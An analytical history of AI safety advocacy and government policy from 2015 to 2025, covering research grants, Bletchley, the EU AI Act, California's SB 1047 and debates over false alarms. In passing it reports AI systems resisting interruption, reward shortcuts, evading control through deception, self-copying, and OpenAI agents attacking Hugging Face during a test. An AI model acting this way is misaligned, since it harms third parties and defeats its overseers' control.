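Musk, who had attended the conference, pledged $10 million for research four days after the letter appeared, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". That summer the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. The teams would study questions such as how a machine can learn what people want by watching them, how to keep weapons under human control, and how AI would affect the economy. The largest grant, $1.5 million,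 went to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy run by Oxford and Cambridge.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied $1,186,000 of the total. Its staff thought other funders would have supported some of the projects, though perhaps not most. They also saw some risk that work on AI safety would encourage counterproductive regulation, but expected the work to reduce that risk on balance. The foundation was wary of regulation in 2015, although critics later accused it of paying for regulation.

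Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, won a grant from the programme. By 2024 he had advised the British government's AI taskforce and joined the American safety institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy judge the applications.

### The Obama administration on superintelligence

People in Washington policy circles were curious about the warnings but not alarmed. In summer 2015, the speakers at ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) debated whether policymakers should worry, and generally agreed that AI could greatly improve society. The next year the White House held five public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and received 161 responses to its request for written comments.

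MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces parts of many of the submissions. Bostrom's institute at Oxford suggested four research topics, including how to stop a learning machine from resisting interruption and how to stop it from collecting its reward by a destructive shortcut. The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it too wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It also asked the government to consider limiting automated decisions where machines act too fast for people to oversee them, a worry Wiener had raised in 1960. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that AI was "unlikely to herald the end times" and warned officials not to use alarming language.

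In its report that October, the White House described the intelligence explosion and the fear that people might end up "extinct at worst". It concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were sound. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that already existed, and fund some research on longer-term capabilities.

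That was a sensible argument in 2016. Research on machines that cheat to earn a reward is useful for both cleaning robots and superintelligence, and nobody could yet build a system dangerous enough to need special rules. But the argument works only while the same policies address both present harms and loss of control. By 2023 governments had to choose between measures that each addressed only one of these problems, or adopt both. For example, a law that makes companies report their largest training runs is aimed at loss of control. It doesn't help a defendant whom a biased program has labelled dangerous, who would need a separate measure such as a ban on that program.

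MIRI called the report "very promising", although its authors had told the government to do very little. Barack Obama told *Wired* that general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he had asked his security advisers to worry more about nearer dangers, though he saw "some prudence" in watching for signs of general AI.

The White House gave more space to fairness. It cited evidence of racial bias in software that judges used for bail and sentencing, and a photo program that had labelled dark-skinned people as gorillas. It also connected fairness with safety, because in both cases well-meaning developers can build a system that does something they did not foresee.

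### From Asilomar to Sacramento

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The participants agreed on 23 principles, which combine AI ethics and AI safety more deliberately than any earlier text. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for courts to be able to check an AI system's reasoning (principle 8), for people to control their data (12), and for the wealth that AI creates to be shared (15). They also call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" (21), strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves (22), and superintelligence that serves all of humanity (23).

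Kevin Kiley, a Republican in the California State Assembly, turned the Asilomar principles into a resolution. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces all 23, including what they say about superintelligence, and declares support for them as "guiding values". Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 of the legislature's 120 members as sponsors, and the State Senate passed the resolution unanimously that August. Kiley told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them.

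The wording of California's endorsement clearly came from the Asilomar AI Principles. But the legislators gave up nothing by voting for it, and they could support the principles on privacy and shared prosperity without believing any of the claims about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) acknowledges that the principles create no enforceable rules.

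### The separate history of AI ethics

AI ethics reached governments by another route, through tests of systems already in use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The program had rated 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. The company that sold the program disputed the analysis. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It was wrong for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

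These findings required no forecast, and officials could act on them. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Under these principles, AI should respect human rights, work safely and allow people to understand and challenge its decisions. In November 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI, which opposes its use for social scoring and mass surveillance. Neither text is binding or sets any rule for superintelligence, but together they gave governments a shared vocabulary.

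The same concerns led to stronger measures. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act with strict rules for risky uses such as hiring, credit and policing. In October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the Biden White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the Blueprint's five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the chance to deal with a person instead of a machine.

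In the summer of 2023 California's legislators considered two resolutions, one from each tradition. The first committed them to the Blueprint's principles, and ChatGPT had written it in January, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2023). The second repeated the legislature's earlier endorsement of Asilomar in terms that Assembly staff called virtually identical. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records that the Assembly passed the Asilomar resolution by 74 votes to none and that the Senate sent it to a committee on 23 August, the same day the Blueprint resolution completed its passage. AI ethics thus won a vote without an open letter from famous people, though this doesn't show that one resolution displaced the other, since the legislators had already endorsed Asilomar.

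### Britain's turn in 2023

The British government published a white paper on AI on 29 March 2023, a week after the date on the pause letter. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) noted in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* that it promised a "proportionate and pro-innovation" approach. In the foreword, the UK government (2023) wrote about better public services and high-quality jobs. The white paper discussed existential risk only briefly, describing it as high in impact but low in probability.

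Within three months the government had changed its emphasis. In late April it announced £100 million for a taskforce, at first mainly to help Britain build and use the new kind of AI. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. The Statement on AI Risk appeared six days later, and on 7 June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. Later that month he put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written in April that companies must slow the race to "God-like AI". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank concerned with extreme risks, praised the white paper in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* but pointed out how much had happened since March.

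In his October speech, Sunak called loss of control one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases", told people not to lose sleep over it, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The government would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models for every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. He also proposed an international panel on the science of AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Von der Leyen had suggested something similar in September.

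### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the causes. This wording uses the language of alignment research, although the declaration does not mention extinction. Bengio and colleagues point out that the governments also recognised the effects of AI on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy in the same text.

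Concerns from both fields could appear in the same document, but they still competed for the agenda. In September, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) published a commentary complaining that the organisers had centred the summit on "safety" rather than privacy, jobs or human rights, and that talk of imminent superintelligence was speculative. On the day the summit opened, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech in London. She described an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

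Harris also announced an American AI Safety Institute. The British institute inherited the taskforce and its £100 million, while Congress allowed the American one up to $10 million in its first budget. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea set up institutes over the following year. The British institute was the world's first with government backing, according to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It tested models before their release, but only because the companies agreed to let it.

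The proposed panel became the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio. Its first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues dropped the first four subjects from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most advanced models, and left the broader questions to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means the best-known scientific report to come out of Bletchley no longer covers much of AI ethics.

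### Thresholds in Washington and Brussels

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. Much of it continued the Blueprint's work on civil rights, privacy and employment. The new part concerned models so capable that they might help an amateur to make a biological weapon, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Anyone training a model above a certain size had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests.

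The European Union took longer to reach a similar position. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI but had no rules for models that can be put to thousands of uses. The Future of Life Institute lobbied from that year for the Act to cover such models, and member governments had drafted some provisions before ChatGPT existed. In April 2023, more than 50 experts, including Gebru, also called for the Act to cover these models. That month, the members of the European Parliament negotiating the Act wrote that they disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarmist statements but shared its main concern.

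France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that November, partly to protect European start-ups. In December the negotiators reached a compromise that required all developers of general-purpose models to document them, and those whose models posed "systemic risk" to do much more. The Act became law in 2024. Both governments measure size by the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model.

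| | US executive order, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training calculations that trigger the rules | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ | One fifth of the threshold | Twice the threshold |
| Main duties | Report the training run, its security and the results of safety tests | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| Wording on loss of control | Evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

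The European wording on control is the same as Bletchley's. The legislators also listed models that copy themselves, and they put harmful bias and discrimination in the same passage, so a developer has to consider these risks together. President Trump revoked the order containing the American rules in January 2025, and the European rules began to apply that August.

### How much ChatGPT explains

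Before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, the advocates had secured only a few modest results from governments: some cautious paragraphs in an American report, a Californian resolution without legal force, and a sentence in Britain's 2021 AI strategy promising to take the long-term risk from non-aligned AGI seriously. Over the next thirteen months, governments held the Bletchley summit, founded two institutes, issued the executive order and agreed on the European Act. The arguments about goals and control had barely changed, so ChatGPT and its successors must account for much of the difference.

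China is a rough comparison, because Western warnings of extinction had little to do with its domestic rules. Its regulations on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the American order and the European deal. They dealt mainly with forbidden content, accuracy and personal data, and did not single out the largest models. A popular chatbot was apparently enough to make a government regulate AI, though not to make it address the risk of losing control of AI.

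The British white paper also suggests that ChatGPT alone does not explain why the government changed its emphasis. The paper played down existential risk even though it came out four months after ChatGPT and two weeks after GPT-4. The change came later, after the pause letter, Hinton's resignation, the meeting with the companies and the Statement. But officials had drafted much of the paper before anyone had used ChatGPT, which weakens this evidence. The later change may just have been a delayed response to ChatGPT.

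Sunak and von der Leyen quoted the Statement exactly, but this does not by itself show that it influenced policy, because speechwriters often look for a quotation to support a decision that somebody has already made. Von der Leyen used it to introduce an AI Act that the Commission had proposed two years earlier. The legal texts are stronger evidence of influence because they mention deception and self-copying. Those ideas came from people who worried about superintelligence, and lawmakers who were thinking only about chatbots and bias had no reason to include them.

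The origins of the rules for the largest models can also be traced. The Centre for the Governance of AI began as a programme at Bostrom's institute. In July 2023 its researchers, with staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, proposed that developers of "frontier" models should have to report to governments and meet safety standards. The executive order followed in October.

### Ethics researchers, companies and China

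Ethics researchers deserve most of the credit for the parts of these texts that deal with discrimination, privacy and work. They had secured the OECD principles, the Blueprint and the core of the European Act before ChatGPT was released. They may also have made the rest easier to adopt, because by 2023 officials were used to the idea that outsiders should examine a company's AI.

The companies' influence is harder to separate from that of the advocates. Sunak said that leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of the risks. A letter from philosophers alone would probably have moved him less. Campaigners also complained about personal ties. The Citizens (2023) pointed out that Matt Clifford, one of the summit's two chief organisers, was on leave from an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind.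 Byline Times (2023) noted that Christiano had worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Open Philanthropy's executive director when the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million. These ties are fair reasons to ask for disclosure, and they show who could get the government's attention, but not that it would have decided differently without them. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025, according to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), but that is poor evidence about his reasons in 2023.

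Commercial interest explains why governments regulated AI lightly better than it explains why they took up the risk of extinction. Britain relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, seven American companies agreed to voluntary commitments in July 2023, and lobbyists in Brussels tried to weaken the rules for general-purpose models.

Rivalry with China was already driving American policy in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips. A year later, the administration based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Worries about Chinese spies and biological weapons alone might have been reason enough to find out who was training the largest models. But the rivalry doesn't explain why Sunak invited China to Bletchley against the wishes of some in his own party, or why American officials added evasion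 of human control to the list of dangers.

### The money in Washington

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described "a small army" of effective altruists dominating the White House's and Congress's approach to AI. The Daily Beast added that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has long advised the Pentagon, had heavily shaped the executive order and taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy.

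David Sacks, who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, called this funding "propaganda money". Fortune (2025) printed the reply that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks of AI and realise its benefits. As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But a survey published at the start of 2022, before most of the spending, had found a similar gap, with 78% in China and 35% in the United States, so most of the money cannot have caused it. American opinion had become slightly more favourable between the two polls.

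The fellows are a more serious matter, because a congressional aide who drafts a bill can have more influence than a famous signatory. But Congress passed no law on the risks of advanced AI in 2023 or 2024, so if the fellows were placed there to get one, the effort failed. The money probably had more effect on the executive order, which a few officials could write without a vote. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had recently worked in the White House and had earlier founded a research centre at Georgetown University with Open Philanthropy's money. That centre studied China and national security as well as AI safety, so the foundation also helped to fund work on one of the rival explanations.

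AlgorithmWatch (2025) complains that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. This has some force, because a foundation that pays for salaries, research and conferences can make one concern look more pressing than another. But foundations also paid for work on present harms, and ethics researchers got much of what they wanted in the order and the Act.

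### What would have happened anyway

Nobody can rerun 2023 without the advocates, so the table gives judgements and not measurements.

| Step | Would it have happened without the advocates? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants of 2015 | Probably not | Few others were paying for such work |
| White House report of 2016 | Yes, with little on superintelligence | Its main subjects were jobs, fairness and research |
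| California's resolution of 2018 | Almost certainly not | They wrote the text |
| OECD and UNESCO texts | Yes | They grew out of AI ethics |
| Britain's £100 million taskforce | Yes, as an industrial programme | The government announced it before its turn to safety |
| Bletchley summit and the British institute | Probably not in that form | ChatGPT alone had not produced a focus on loss of control |
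| US executive order | Yes, mostly | The Blueprint and ChatGPT had prepared the way |
| Its reporting rule for the largest models | Perhaps, for reasons of national security | Advocates supplied much of the design |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The Commission proposed it in 2021 |
| Its rules for systemic risk | Uncertain | Several groups wanted rules for general-purpose models |

The advocates' influence is hardest to judge in the European rules. The wording about control and self-copying came from their side of the debate, but the threshold also suited governments that wanted to spare smaller European companies. ChatGPT had alarmed the European Parliament and ethicists were pressing it, so it would probably have demanded some rules for general-purpose models even without the advocates. Those rules might have concentrated on copyright, bias and documentation, and applied to large and small developers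 alike.

Britain is the strongest example of the advocates' influence. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on something after Brexit and the companies were willing to attend, so a summit on AI would have been likely by the end of 2023 anyway. Without the advocates, a summit on loss of control would have been much less likely. But by the Paris summit of February 2025, Brookings observes, policymakers had moved away from existential risk.

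## 2024 and 2025: the political backlash and the charge of false alarms

Paris was one of several setbacks for the advocates. Between September 2024 and June 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks, President Trump scrapped the American rules for the largest models, and the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Meanwhile, critics complained that advocates kept raising alarms and nothing ever happened.

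### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces a late version. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and from 2026 an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year.

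Critical harm included mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It also included equally serious harm by an AI system acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. The bill therefore covered loss of control, but not extinction.

The State Senate passed SB-1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May, and then the opposition organised. *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (The Markup, 2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter against the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while Ng, LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li opposed it. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Amodei said in June that such rules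 were too early. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic decided that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Opponents called the bill a product of doomsday thinking. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of its sponsors, told KQED that people could support it without believing in a murderous AI, since hackers and hostile states could do enough damage with AI's help. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quoted a better objection from Ng, that lawmakers should regulate the applications of AI and not the technology. That approach works well for medical devices or hiring software, where a company chooses the use and can be held responsible for it, but less well for a general model that a stranger might use to design a pathogen. It also would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them and they had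 no application yet.

The burden on open-source developers was a more serious problem, because a developer who publishes a model cannot control what other people do with their copies. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman that he shared the aim of making developers accountable, but that public bodies and groups of researchers train large models too.

The State Assembly approved the bill in August, by 41 votes to 9 according to Fortune (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict rules even for trivial tasks.

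These reasons are consistent only if Newsom wanted rules based on use, as Ng did, since the danger of small models is otherwise an argument for a wider bill. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought Newsom had exaggerated the burden, because the bill mostly required companies to have, publish and follow a safety policy.

Newsom disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He wanted rules based on evidence, and named the American AI Safety Institute as one body that was gathering it.

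### Washington, Paris and London

Hendrycks had argued for putting safety tests into state law. Most companies were already testing their models to comply with Biden's executive order, he said, but an order was "rescindable by some future administration". Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance".

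JD Vance, the vice-president, took this message to the Paris summit on 11 February. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he announced that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, but by building power stations and chip factories. Like Ng, he suspected that big companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.

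Adamson and Madhani (2025) described Vance's speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. He refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025), and Britain did not sign it either. Vance never discussed whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. He argued that too much would be lost through caution, and ended by saying that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

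Three days after the speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He still wanted it to study risks "from the models themselves", and cited Bengio's report on the subject. Ian Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, said in Fortune (2025) that it had focused on security from the start.

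The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would keep testing models under voluntary agreements but concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its published task list did not mention loss of control.

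AI ethics arguably lost more than AI safety did. Kyle removed bias from the British institute's work and left it to other government programmes, and Trump's new order opposed "engineered social agendas" in AI. Both governments continued to test for catastrophic misuse. The changes came from new priorities or from elections, and neither government had found new evidence that AI was safer than people thought in 2023.

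### People have always feared new technology

At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world. Kevin Roose, a columnist for the newspaper, said at the same event that advocates had a problem with crying wolf, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. The evidence for Guo's complaint, which was about technology in general, is quite different from the evidence for Roose's, which was about AI.

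People have feared some technologies too much. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of railway carriages drove passengers mad. But hardly anyone thought that trains or electric light would kill the whole human race.

In the few cases where people did fear the end of the world, scientists could check whether the danger was real. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without harming the planet. Nobody can do a similar check for superintelligence, and some of the people most worried about it are leading experts on AI.

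Guo's argument justifies starting with a low probability. Humanity has survived every technology it has invented, so anyone who thinks the next one might kill everybody should explain why. The advocates have tried to explain this since Wiener, and a critic still has to say where their explanation goes wrong.

Many people remember the "millennium bug" as a false alarm too. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and some people expected computers to fail everywhere on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, but governments and companies had spent years and billions of dollars correcting the software. A warning that leads people to fix a problem can look foolish afterwards.

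### GPT-2, 2019

The favourite example of a false alarm about AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI supposedly called too dangerous to release. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and releasing a much smaller one. It was worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale, and did not mention extinction.

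OpenAI called its decision to delay releasing GPT-2 an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) quoted that passage and argued for releasing the model. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers thought the delay was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

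OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. By August, more than five other groups had told the company they had built copies of it, so withholding it had gained only a little time. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* also described a study by outside researchers in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The company released the full model in November, nine months after announcing it, and reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

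OpenAI was therefore too cautious about GPT-2 itself. But it correctly expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent. Spammers and propagandists did start using language models once the models wrote well enough. The episode is a fair reason to doubt an AI company that calls its latest product dangerous, but it is almost no evidence about extinction, because nobody had predicted that.

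### The pause letter, 2023

Critics also cite the pause letter of March 2023. AI companies did not pause, and the models that followed GPT-4 caused no great harm to people. If the signatories had predicted a catastrophe within six months or a year, they would have been badly wrong.

They made no such prediction. They wrote that advanced AI could pose profound risks, but gave no probability or date. Yudkowsky was far more confident. In *Time* that month, he wrote that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under existing conditions. But he did not say that GPT-4's successor would be powerful enough, and he has generally refused to give dates.

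A request for caution can be a mistake even if it is not a failed prediction. Evacuating a city disrupts people's lives even if the storm turns away. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed models that many people later found useful, and nobody can show that it would have prevented any particular harm. Some proposals were clearly too strict. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended outside audits and other demanding rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, about one two-hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Meta had already given away a model above that level, and nothing terrible happened.

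The letter's signatories wrote that companies were building systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. This claim gained support in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI failed to predict or control its own agents.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, did contain dates. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Scott Alexander and three others. They describe a fictional company that automates programming in March 2027 and has superintelligence by about the end of that year. In one ending, the AI systems kill nearly everybody with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, people slow AI development in time and keep control.

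Kokotajlo and his co-writers considered 2027 a plausible year for these events, but they were not confident in it. When the scenario came out, his median date was 2028 and most of theirs were later. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, was therefore wrong to treat the scenario as a claim that superintelligence would "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares came closer to certainty in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September, but they gave no date.

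El Louadi also argued that there was no evidence for the scenario. He found no case of an AI system that kept improving itself, and noted that humans had devised every major design advance between 2023 and 2025. This was a reasonable summary when he wrote it. His evidence for diminishing returns was weaker. Annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But the maximum score is 100, and the best models were already near 90, so the gains had to shrink however fast the models were improving.

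The scenario's record so far is mixed. Its writers checked their predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had been about two thirds as fast as they had predicted. By the end of that year Kokotajlo expected the main events around 2030, which critics saw as a retreat. Then progress sped up. In the scenario, AI makes research 50% faster in early 2026. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic suggests an effect of roughly that size, though later in the year. By November Kokotajlo had returned to 2027 as the most likely year for AI research to be fully automated.

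Nobody can call *AI 2027* a false alarm yet, because the decisive events it describes are still in the future. If 2028 ends without anything like them, critics will have a strong case against its writers as forecasters, but a weaker one against people who never accepted the dates.

### What a quiet decade can show

Suppose the chance that AI destroys humanity is 1% a year. The chance of getting through one year is then 99%, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. So humanity would probably survive the decade even if the danger were real.

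A quiet decade is therefore weak evidence that the risk is zero. A reader might start out thinking that a risk of 1% a year and no risk at all are equally likely. A quiet decade is certain if there is no risk and 90% likely if the risk is 1% a year, so afterwards the reader should still put the chance that the risk is real at 0.90 ÷ 1.90, or about 47%. Quiet years are much stronger evidence against a forecast of high annual risk. At 20% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 11%.

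The evidence from past years is weaker still because most advocates do not think the risk is constant. They expect the danger to come from systems much more capable than GPT-4, so the fact that GPT-4 killed nobody is consistent with their view. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that cannot be proved wrong before 2043.

Critics still have a legitimate complaint that if years without a catastrophe never count against a warning, people cannot learn from experience whether to believe it. Advocates can answer by saying in advance what they expect to see before a catastrophe, such as AI systems that automate research or resist their developers' control, and by lowering their estimates of the risk if capable systems continue to show no such behavior.

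### AI as a normal technology

Most critics argue against the advocates without offering a detailed alternative. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor offered one in "AI as Normal Technology," an essay published less than two weeks after *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge.

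Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The later stages are slow even when the invention is impressive. Electric motors were available for decades before they made factories much more productive, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A widely used program for detecting sepsis in hospital patients turned out to miss two thirds of cases, and failures like that make hospitals wary. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that a misaligned system would ever be in a position to cause catastrophic harm, because people would require it to work reliably on less important tasks before trusting it with anything critical.

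Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the many advocates who favour non-proliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain the most powerful models. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at preventing and absorbing harm whoever has the models. For example, non-proliferation would keep a terrorist from getting a model that could help make a pathogen, while resilience would put more effort into checking orders for dangerous DNA, spotting outbreaks and producing vaccines quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that non-proliferation is hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that it concentrates power in a few companies whose failure would then be much more serious.

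Resilience is sensible under almost any forecast, but it depends on surviving the first failures and learning from them, and those who warn of extinction fear a failure that humanity could not recover from. Alexander replied in July 2025 that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, often without their employers' permission. He also argued that AI could transform AI research inside a few companies before the rest of the economy had adapted.

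That November the two groups published a list of points they agreed on. Both thought that the AI of the time was a normal technology, that a system able to do everything people can do would not be, and that governments should demand more openness from AI companies. They disagreed mainly about whether such a system would come soon.

The gap in 2026 between AI's benchmark scores and its performance in real work supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of products and adoption. The speed-up at Anthropic suggests that their view fits AI research less well. An AI company can use a new model internally on the day training ends, without having to satisfy a regulator or persuade customers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to far exceed human ability in relatively few intellectual tasks, and mathematics now looks like an important exception.

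Narayanan and Kapoor's main reassurance relies on people testing a system before giving it access to anything important, but in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. On the other hand, nobody needed a new theory of alignment to see what had gone wrong. A better-sealed test environment and a quicker response to the earlier warning signs might have stopped the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary precautions of this kind.

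### New warnings and new laws

The advocates did not become more moderate after these defeats. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement lists human extinction among its concerns, along with the loss of jobs, freedom and control.

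Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the call to ban superintelligence, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, Susan Rice, a former adviser to Obama and Biden, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 other people also signed. The statement is hard to dismiss as the work of one movement because its signatories were so varied, though most of the famous ones had no special knowledge of AI. No government imposed the ban, and the signatories did not explain how anyone would enforce it or who would decide that a scientific consensus on safety existed.

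Several states passed narrower laws. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to recommend a better approach. In June 2025 they proposed making companies disclose more about their safety work. Wiener wrote a new bill along those lines, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. New York and Illinois then passed their own laws.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Main duties of large frontier developers |
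|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
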